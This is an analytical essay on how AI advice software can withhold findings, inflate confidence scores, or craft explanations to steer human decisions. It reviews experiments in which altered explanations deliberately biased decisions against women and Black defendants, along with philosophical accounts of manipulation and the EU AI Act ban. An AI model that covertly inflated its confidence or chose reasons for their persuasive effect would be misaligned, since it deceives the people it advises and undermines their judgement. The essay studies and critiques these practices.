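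A person's errors can therefore justify withholding a particular item when there is good evidence that this person will misuse it. They don't justify keeping the policy secret, since the doctor in the disease example makes no errors once she knows the rule. The case for withholding is weak if an explanation would correct the mistake, and even if it wouldn't, withholding is still paternalism unless the person has agreed to it.

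### Advice that leads people to investigate less

People have limited attention, and software can save them effort by leaving out what they wouldn't have time to read. This justifies a short first screen, but not refusing to show the rest to someone who asks, because that person has decided that the information is worth the effort.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model an ideal reasoner who receives AI advice, decides how much to investigate further, at a cost, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of investigating, since the person who investigates often bears that cost alone.

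In their example, a patient may be in one of three states, and a doctor decides whether to treat:

| Patient's state | Chance | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, but investigating takes up 0.244 of that, leaving 0.120. The researchers then add a perfectly accurate flag for severe patients. She treats the flagged patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Unflagged patients have a two-thirds chance of being harmed by treatment, and investigating could gain her at most a small benefit for the low-risk ones, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth 0.3, which is 17.6% less than the 0.364 they were worth without AI.

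This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, because the doctor is better off, although the patients are worse off. Her net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.3 because she no longer spends attention investigating. If a hospital hid the flag to keep her investigating, it would be putting the patients' interests ahead of hers, so its reason would be a difference of aims rather than a wish to spare her attention. The hospital would probably do better to show her more, because software that identified all three states would raise the value of her decisions to 0.6 with no investigation.

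Chen and colleagues prove that, for the broad family of investigation costs they study, this loss can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy, whatever the choices and payoffs. With more states, advice can get worse as it becomes more informative, until it is informative enough to replace the investigation it discourages. They recommend that auditors of advice systems record follow-up tests and searches as well as final decisions.

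### When the adviser wants something else

Dughmi and Xu describe an adviser whose aim differs from the client's but might be better for the client. An investor must buy one of two stocks and cares only about short-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be any of three types. One type returns nothing in the short or long term. A moderate type returns slightly more than 1 in the short term and 1 in the long term. A volatile type returns 2 in the short term and nothing in the long term. The adviser knows each stock's type and cares about long-term returns.

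An investor with full information buys a volatile stock whenever there is one, and earns an average long-term return of 1/3. The adviser can raise this to 5/9 by recommending the moderate stock when exactly one of the two is moderate, and otherwise picking at random. The investor follows the recommendation because the recommended stock still has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other. But the average short-term return, which is what the investor cares about, falls from about 1.44 under full information to about 1.0.

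If the adviser is acting for the investor's long-term good, this is close to paternalism. Dughmi and Xu suggest that the adviser may simply be protecting a reputation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the model can't justify the policy. A difference in aims explains why a sender gains from withholding information, but someone still has to argue that the sender's aim should prevail. That argument is easier to make when the aim is to protect a third party, such as a patient, than when it is to earn the sender a commission.

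In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) model an ideal reasoner who disagrees with an AI. The AI may have noticed something the person missed, or it may have given different weight to things they both saw. People defer more readily when they have missed something. Suppose a radiologist finds that the AI is right 80% of the time when it has noticed something new and 40% of the time when it has only weighed the findings differently, and that the two situations are equally common. If the software shows its reasons, she defers only when it has noticed something new. If it hides them, the AI has a 60% chance of being right in every disagreement, so she always defers. As in the prosecutor example, she is persuaded in the weak cases because she can't tell them from the strong ones. Her accuracy on these disagreements falls from 70% to 60%, as Blackwell's result would suggest.

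The result can change if the radiologist also cares about her reputation. Less skilled people may reject good advice to look as confident as skilled ones. When the AI hides its reasons, skilled people defer to it more often, so deferring no longer suggests a lack of skill. In Li and colleagues' model, this can make decisions more accurate overall. Hiding the reasons can also prompt people to gather more evidence, since they can't settle a disagreement with the AI by checking its reasons. The hospital would justify hiding the reasons on the grounds that the radiologist's wish to look competent conflicts with the patient's interest in a correct diagnosis.

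### Rules that nobody announces

The model assumes that the sender chooses a rule, the receiver knows it, and the sender can't hide or distort the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients if they want to publish in the major medical journals. Kamenica adds the example of schools, whose grading policies are public. But the rules that advice software follows are rarely public, and a company can change them in an update without telling users.

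A sender can persuade even when only partly committed to a rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender whose announced rule applies only some of the time, and who otherwise sends whatever message suits them. Suppose the scan company overrides its software for a random 20% of patients and flags them all, and the doctor knows this. The company can still get 600 scans by having the software flag fewer healthy patients. But if it overrides the software for more than 3/7 of patients, over 300 healthy patients get flags even if the software flags no healthy patients. A flagged patient then has less than a 50% chance of being ill, so the doctor stops ordering scans.

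Other work considers senders who can run studies in private and choose which results to show. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that such a sender can do as well as one who commits to a rule, provided that the sender can run at least one study and the receiver can respond with an action the sender likes no better than any the persuasive rule produces. In the scan example, that action is refusing to scan. However, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) finds that a sender who commits to one public study but can secretly run more loses some of the benefit if the receiver is unsure enough how many more the sender could run, and if picking among their results would help the sender.

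Repeated contact can replace an announcement because, as Dughmi and Xu note, a sender who deals with the same people for a long time has to protect its credibility. A doctor who scans every flagged patient will find that half of them are healthy, and would notice if the share rose. She learns much less about unflagged patients, because she doesn't scan them.

Real senders also don't know exactly how the receiver will respond. If the company assumed that the doctor's threshold was 50% when it was really 75%, it would flag 600 patients and get no scans. Similarly, Robertson finds that a prosecutor can still persuade a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how much she minds. A reliance model supplies this kind of knowledge about the receiver. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies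 a sender who has to learn it over many rounds, seeing only what the receiver does and not knowing what else she has learned. Advice software that records only whether people accepted its recommendations is in much the same position.

The assumption that people follow Bayes's rule is harder to defend. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that exact Bayesian updating is intractable when the message is free-form text, such as advice from a language model. People who don't know the rule, or don't think to use it, also lose the protection it gave the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would benefit the sender more than the one they model, but their proof assumes rational receivers. If the doctor understands the flags, the company can get at most 600 scans. If she took every flag to mean illness, the company could get all 1,000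 patients scanned by flagging every one.

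## Altered confidence scores and explanations, and what counts as manipulation

In the persuasion model, the prosecutor has to report what his investigation found, but advice software can overstate its confidence or give reasons that had nothing to do with its recommendation. Two research teams have tried this on people who didn't know about the changes, using reliance models to choose what to show them. Some participants made better decisions as a result. Others, as the researchers intended, made decisions that were more unfair to women or to Black defendants. Most people would readily call the unfair version manipulation, but whether the helpful version is also manipulation depends on what makes an influence wrongful.

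### Showing more confidence than the advice deserves

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the advice is right, so advice given with 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked whether people would do better with confidence scores that were deliberately too high.

Online participants each did one of four tasks, and each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants answered by placing a pointer on a scale running from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. The advice then appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move the pointer. They earned more for confidence in a right answer and less for confidence in a wrong one.

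| Task | Participants | Right before advice | Right after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two periods a painting belongs to | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Which of two American cities a photograph shows | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Whether a Reddit comment is sarcastic | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Which of two income levels a person has | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

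The advice in this first round was roughly calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues had produced it by averaging the answers of earlier participants who worked without help, although the survey questions referred to an AI. In every task, people would have done better by copying the advice, but they moved the pointer only about half the time.

The researchers used these records to train a reliance model with two parts. One part predicts whether a person will move the pointer at all, and the other predicts how far. Both use the person's confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age, sex and education. Vodrahalli and colleagues then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would, according to the model, lead to the best final answers. If *p* is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the display shows

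shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β)), where *A* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence score unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and every recommendation appears with at least 73% confidence. The change never reverses the recommendation. The fitted curve had a large β, so even recommendations the model only slightly favored appeared with considerable confidence.

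In a simplified model from the same paper, overstating the AI's confidence can help because some people follow advice only when its confidence exceeds their own by, say, 10 percentage points. Suppose one of them is 65% sure of an answer, and the AI disagrees with 70% confidence and is right in 70% of these disagreements. If the software shows 70%, the person keeps an answer that is usually wrong. Showing 76% makes the person switch to an answer that is usually right, but leaves them 6 points too sure of it. The best overstatement in this model is therefore the smallest one that changes the person's mind, and it is worth making only if the benefit of the better answer outweighs the harm of the false certainty.

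Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the fitted curve on 50 new American participants per task, randomly assigned to see the original or the inflated figures. Inflation improved participants' accuracy and their confidence in the right answer in nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. Among British participants, again 50 per task, inflation raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The accuracy gain was statistically significant for the American and British groups combined, though each comparison within a task had only about 25 people per group.

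A further experiment on paintings makes it less clear what helped. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.2% among people who saw the original confidence scores, and from 69.9% to 82.7% among those who saw the inflated ones. Another group saw the same near-certain score on every recommendation, so they couldn't tell how sure the adviser was of each painting, and their accuracy still rose from 70.3% to 81.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come simply from pushing people towards an adviser that was much better than they were.

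Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use yet, though they think it could become usable with an accurate enough model of the user. They also suggest that it may help people with a poor feel for probability, who might otherwise misread a number like 0.7. They didn't study experts, or how people would adapt over time.

### When inflated confidence does harm

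A later study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect. Its 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

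| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Participants who noticed that confidence was too low or too high | 12 of 42 | – | 11 of 42 |

Overstated confidence raised the rate of over-reliance from 28% to 41%, and understated confidence raised the rate of under-reliance from 73% to 83%. In both cases, participants lost a good part of the advice's benefit.

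The two results are compatible if inflation helps only people who would otherwise follow the advice too little. In the earlier study, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time and the participants 64%, so almost any push towards the advice was a good one. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time gives people many more chances to follow wrong advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same tendency with their reliance model, which predicted a gain of 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate and only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. A designer who inflates confidence is assuming that the software is better than this user on this kind of case, and the user can't check whether that is true.

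In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognized the problem. Participants responded by trusting the AI's predictions less in general, whereas an ideal reasoner would have just corrected the confidence scores by 10 points. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their final results were no better. Telling people afterwards that a display was misleading doesn't necessarily undo its effect.

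### Explanations built to produce a decision

An explanation gives software another way to influence a decision without changing the recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin studied explanations that score how far each feature of a case pushed the AI towards its recommendation. LIME and SHAP, two common methods for calculating these scores, are meant to describe what the AI model actually did.

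For each new case, the researchers chose the decision they wanted the person to make. The software started with random scores and gradually adjusted them until the reliance model described earlier predicted that decision. The only other requirement was that the scores should add up to support for the AI's recommendation. The method needs no access to the AI model, so the scores presented as the AI's reasons are chosen for their effect and not drawn from its actual reasons.

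To improve decisions, Li and Yin set the method's target to an estimate that combined a person's independent answer with the AI's recommendation and was generally more accurate than either. To bias decisions, they set the target by group. In the income task, the target was "over $50,000 a year" for every man and "not over $50,000" for every woman. In the task about reoffending within two years, it was "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white ones. For political text, it was "biased" if the text leaned Democratic and "not biased" if it leaned Republican. For abusive text, it was "toxic" if the victims were white and "not toxic" if they were Black.

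| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
| People whose decisions trained the reliance model | 78 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Accuracy of the reliance model | 74% | 79% | 65% | 76% |
| People who saw LIME or SHAP scores | 151 | 160 | 119 | 173 |
| People who saw scores meant to improve decisions | 77 | 84 | 69 | 46 |
| Result | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate | No significant difference |
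| People who saw scores meant to bias decisions | 82 | 92 | 71 | 65 |
| Result | Less fair | Less fair | Less fair | Less fair, but only marginally significant |

The researchers measured fairness by comparing error rates for the two groups in each task. In the reoffending task, for example, they compared how often participants wrongly predicted a new offence for white and Black defendants who didn't reoffend. The biased explanations widened the gap in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for biased text. Everyone working on the same task received the same AI predictions, so the explanations alone caused the difference. The helpful explanations made no difference for toxic text, perhaps because people with ordinary explanations already got more than 80% of those cases right.

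Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, but their evidence is indirect. After the tasks, participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, fit with their own reasoning, clarity and satisfaction, and rated their trust in the AI. The ratings didn't differ significantly between altered and ordinary explanations. Li and Yin didn't ask participants whether they suspected that the explanations had been altered, so the detection rate is unknown.

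Other studies measured more directly whether people notice, and few did. About a quarter of people spotted miscalibrated confidence unaided. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with its slant detected it, compared with 30% of those who didn't. People who had used the assistant were also more likely to express the view it favoured in a survey afterwards.

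The same procedure produced the helpful and harmful explanations, with a different target for each. Anyone with a good reliance model and a record of past interactions can therefore switch between the two purposes by changing a line of the objective, and the people who receive the advice are unlikely to notice. Li and Yin conclude that such records need protection. Because the procedure is the same for both purposes, nobody can tell from the algorithm alone whether the method is manipulative.

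### What makes an influence manipulative

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation works by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Their account explains why people feel betrayed when they discover they have been manipulated. It does not easily account for open tactics such as constant nagging or an explicit threat to sulk or withdraw friendship, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists as examples of manipulation.

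The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what the manipulator is trying to do to the other person's mind. He holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, such as that beliefs should fit the evidence and fear should be in proportion to the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Exaggerating a danger to frighten a friend is therefore manipulation, but sincerely overestimating it isn't. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this as the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, grants that it explains many standard cases but argues that it fails in the most important ones. The account is difficult to apply to advice software because the designers may have looked only at which display worked and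 never considered what a well-founded belief would be.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. This definition covers tactics that rely on haste, habit or alarm, even if they aren't hidden. It may be too broad. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that graphic warnings about smoking give people no new information, yet don't clearly seem manipulative. The definition may also be too narrow, because some manipulation depends on people thinking. For example, an irreligious politician who quotes scripture wants religious voters to reason that he is one of them and vote for him.

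According to Buijsman and colleagues, Klenk's own proposal emphasizes the manipulator's carelessness, whereas Susser and colleagues emphasize the manipulator's intentions. On Klenk's view, a manipulator aims at a particular result and does not care whether the method helps the person see good reasons for it. Such a manipulator need not want to deceive anyone, and may even use good arguments when they happen to work.

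These accounts differ on whether harm to autonomy is part of the definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm of manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy into competence and authentic values, and worry most about values. An expert whom software misleads about one case may recover once the software is removed, but people who have gradually absorbed preferences from it have no obvious way to tell which values were originally theirs.

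Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which an AI system's influence can vary and ask how to measure each, rather than choosing one definition of manipulation.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The incentive exists when one route from the system's actions to its reward passes through a person's beliefs or behaviour. A later section looks at how training creates such incentives.
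- **Intent.** A system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. This isn't a claim about consciousness, and it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. It separates a regular pattern from an accident.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced.
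- **Harm.** One definition asks whether the person would have been better off without the action. That comparison needs a baseline, and choosing one involves disputed value judgements.

Software that uses a reliance model scores high on the first two axes almost by definition, because it predicts the response to each possible display and picks the display that best serves its objective. Disagreement about these systems is therefore mostly about covertness and harm.

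### Four ways to influence one doctor

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is healthy, and accurate software puts the chance of disease at 70%. The designer wants correct diagnoses but hasn't told the doctor how the software chooses what to show. The software might withhold its estimate because it predicts that she will misuse it, or show it when she is most likely to accept it. It might show the true reasons she will find most convincing instead of those that most affected the estimate. It might also display 85% instead of 70%.

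| | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Too little reflection | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the finding | Hidden, but doesn't clearly exploit a weakness | No | To some degree | Yes, if only the result counts |
| Waiting for a receptive moment | Yes | Only if the designer thinks she judges badly then | Yes, if she is tired or hurried | Yes |
| Choosing the most persuasive true reasons | Yes | Yes, if the designer knows they overstate the case | Partly | Yes |
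| Displaying 85% | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about withholding. The designer isn't trying to give the doctor a bad belief, and may be keeping her from forming one. If a scan company withheld a reassuring result so that she would order another scan, it would be exploiting her assumption that the software shows her what it finds. That would be manipulation under the hidden-influence account, and also under Noggle's, because the company would want her to worry more than the evidence warrants. The act is the same in both cases, so we can't judge it under either account without knowing its purpose.

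Some ways of timing advice are also manipulative, while others aren't. Noti and Chen's software asked participants for a first estimate before showing them anything. They could see that it did this, and it gave them more reason to think. Software could instead track a doctor's fatigue and show its recommendation at the end of a night shift because she is thinking less then. That is manipulation on every account except perhaps Noggle's, and on his too if the designer realizes that tired people judge evidence badly.

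Inflated confidence comes closest to manipulation on all the accounts. It gives the doctor a false belief about the evidence in order to produce a true belief about the patient, and on Noggle's account, the false belief counts against the designer whatever the final result. The case is less clear on Sunstein's account, because the doctor may think carefully about the 85% figure. A defender could answer that nobody can deliberate properly with a false figure.

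Inflating confidence scores also depends on secrecy, unlike the prosecutor's investigation, which works on a judge who knows the rule. The formula gives each original figure its own displayed figure, so an ideal reasoner who knew the formula could work back from 85% to 70%, and the inflation would have no effect. It works only on people who don't know about it or can't correct for it. A designer who defends the inflation as a translation into terms people understand has to explain why it would fail if users learned of it.

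Klenk's account comes closest to the test for steering, which is whether the display changes when only the forecast of the person's reaction changes. A policy that scores displays only by their effect takes no account of whether the doctor sees good reasons, even if it gives great weight to whether her answer is right. If that is enough for manipulation, the accuracy-maximizing policies of the earlier sections are manipulative, including those that helped people. Defenders of these policies can reply that aiming for correct decisions leaves room for good reasons in a way that aiming for sales doesn't. But that reply works only if the designer has checked that people understand more, and most of the experiments measured only whether they answered correctly.

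### Misleading people with true statements

The persuasive explanation is the hardest of the four acts to judge, because each statement in it is true. Psychologists call the deliberate version "paltering", which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define in *Artful Paltering* as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. In their example, a recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, who is good enough. While negotiating her pay, he tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. Claire wrongly concludes that he has other good candidates. He would have lied by commission if he had told her so outright, and by omission if she had assumed it on her own and he had not corrected her.

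In the doctor's case, an inflated confidence score resembles lying by commission, and silence may resemble lying by omission. A selective explanation resembles paltering, because the software supplies true statements and the doctor draws the false conclusion herself.

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, with more than 1,750 participants, according to TIME. Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying. Those who paltered did about as well as those who lied, and were likely to gain more than those who told the truth, but ran a greater risk of ending without a deal. Palterers judged their own conduct more leniently than liars judged theirs, because they had said nothing false. But once their targets learned the truth, they judged paltering and lying to be about equally unethical, and the palterer's reputation suffered.

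The targets also judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question. A doctor is in that position when she asks the software "why?" and gets the reasons most likely to convince her, but not when she glances at a list of features she didn't ask for. Explanations given on request may therefore need to meet a higher standard of candour than the recommendations they accompany.

One of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she helped with the data for only one of the pilot studies. The fourth doesn't know. The main experiments therefore don't seem to depend on her data. A bigger question is how far findings about negotiation apply to advice software, since negotiators expect the other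 side to pursue its own interests. A doctor who believes the software is meant to help her may feel more betrayed by a selective explanation than a negotiator would, or less betrayed if it led her to the right diagnosis.

### Whether choosing among truths is manipulation

The argument that selecting true facts can be manipulation starts from listeners' assumption that a speaker has told them what is relevant. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and tells the friend about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but the friend comes away with a false idea of the danger. The speaker has used the friend's trust that the facts were chosen fairly, and checking those facts wouldn't reveal this. Software can do this far more precisely than a person can, because it can test thousands of combinations of true facts against a model of one listener.

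The opposing case is that no adviser can avoid selecting what to show. A scan contains millions of pixels and a credit file hundreds of entries, and a reader given everything would have to select under worse conditions. Even a complete list has to begin with something, and what comes first will have some influence. Carroll and colleagues reject counting all intentional influence as manipulation, because almost every AI system that deals with people influences them, and many are useful for that reason. Their example is a program that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. It changes students' beliefs by design, and students can ask for that. Changing the default on an organ-donor form greatly increases registrations without giving anyone a new reason to register. Some people call that a beneficial manipulation, and others say it harms people by overriding their deliberation, even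 when the result is good.

This second argument shows that selection alone doesn't make advice manipulative, but it doesn't show that all ways of selecting are equally good. One adviser might show a doctor the three features that most affected the recommendation, while another shows her the three she finds hardest to resist. Both leave things out. If she assumes she is seeing the most important reasons, she is right about the first adviser and wrong about the second. Only the second adviser's method depends on her mistake, even when both lists are accurate.

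That suggests a more limited claim, that choosing true statements becomes manipulative when they are chosen for their predicted effect and the person reasonably believes they were chosen for their relevance. Telling the person how the software chooses would correct that belief, at least if they understood and remembered it. Some cases remain difficult. Teachers simplify true accounts to suit their students without announcing it, and few students would object if they found out. The difference may be that a teacher simplifies to help the student understand the subject, and a student who learned more would normally see this as fair. An explanation built to overcome one doctor's resistance has to pass the same test, and it may fail even when the diagnosis is right.

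### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using a manipulative AI system, but only if all of these conditions are met. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

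The definition combines parts of the philosophers' accounts. "Purposefully" reflects the accounts based on intention, but the words "or the effect" mean that a company can't defend itself merely by denying that it meant to distort anyone's choice. Under recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a technique can qualify even if people are aware of it, provided that it still deceives them or they can't resist it. The recital excludes ordinary commercial practices, such as advertising, that comply with the law. The harm requirement makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophical definitions.

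The inflated confidence in the painting quiz would fall outside the ban because nobody suffered significant harm. A lender that gave its loan officers explanations built to make them doubt women's incomes would come much closer to breaking it. The software would distort the officers' judgement and the applicants would suffer the harm, but the Act can apply even when these are different people. A violation would be hard to prove, because a court would have to find that the explanations, and not the officers' own views, changed the decisions. In Li and Yin's experiment, only a comparison between groups of participants revealed the effect.

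Withholding true advice is harder to classify. A regulator could argue that a system uses a deceptive technique when it stays silent to produce a particular decision. A company could answer that silence doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, since the person is no worse informed than before the software was introduced. That answer is weaker if the company has led people to expect the software to report whatever it finds.

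The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports, and the Commission published more than 100 pages of guidance on the Act's prohibitions two days later. The guidance distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to evaluate that information. By that standard, an undisclosed policy of choosing the reasons a particular person can't resist would be hard to classify as lawful persuasion, even if every reason were true. But the guidelines aren't binding, as Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban with final authority.

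## Radiologists who see AI findings only in some cases

Most participants in the experiments described so far were lay people answering unfamiliar questions, and the software's advice was often better than their own answers. Withholding advice from radiologists is harder to defend, because they have trained for years and often know things about the patient that the software doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing radiologists AI predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Two members of the team had run the fact-checking experiment, whose results favoured showing people everything.

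### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The researchers recruited most of their 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists judged old chest X-rays from Stanford University's health system. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat the patient or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

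The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each finding. It uses only the image, while radiologists normally also have the clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can change what an image means. A cloudy area is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the cloudiness could be blood.

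Every radiologist saw the X-ray, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the clinical history, which made four conditions. One group of 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. The Vietnamese group judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A third group of 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups allow a comparison of how the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without advice.

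Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five chest specialists. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. This standard could contain the same systematic errors that human readers make, but the main results held when the researchers constructed it in several other ways.

### Why the predictions didn't help on average

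The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy didn't improve and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average concealed effects in opposite directions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that a finding was absent. An ideal reasoner would not have done worse with the predictions, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that could explain the pattern. They described each radiologist's revision with an equation:

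log odds with the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without the AI

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and treats as evidence only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists differed from this ideal in two ways.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. It is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a person who makes only this mistake still adjusts their judgment in the right direction and always gains something from the advice.

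The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and for one patient a radiologist puts the chance at 50% while the AI predicts 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the prediction looks like further evidence of the finding. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would move from 50% to 79%, and one who used the estimated weights would move to 59%. But the AI may have reached 30% because of the same shadow the radiologist noticed. If only 40% of patients with this pair of readings have the finding, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate to 40%.

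The researchers sorted the radiologists' unaided judgements by what would happen if the radiologists made only this second mistake. They then measured how the average error changed when the AI's prediction was available. The error runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 overall.

| Revision if the radiologist counts the AI as separate evidence | Share of judgements | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
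| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |
| In the right direction but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |

Large gains in a quarter of the judgements almost exactly offset small losses in the rest.

### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each case, given the AI's prediction, was best handled by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI decided almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If it cost enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they did better without the prediction. Cases should therefore go to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to both.

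This policy counts as steering radiologists under the test given earlier. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the same X-rays and AI predictions, but replaced the radiologists' expected reactions with those of ideal reasoners, many more cases went to a radiologist with the AI's prediction.

The study did not test the policy on live patients. Its calculation handles one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. But they may read the remaining cases differently if they know that software has removed the easy ones. The conclusion also depends on the AI, since a more accurate model would probably leave fewer cases to radiologists. The researchers don't claim that their result extends to generative AI.

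Researchers have already tried part of this division of labour in breast screening. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study of 31,301 participants in which software automatically labelled 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal and left the other 36.4% to radiologists.

### A selective policy in German breast screening

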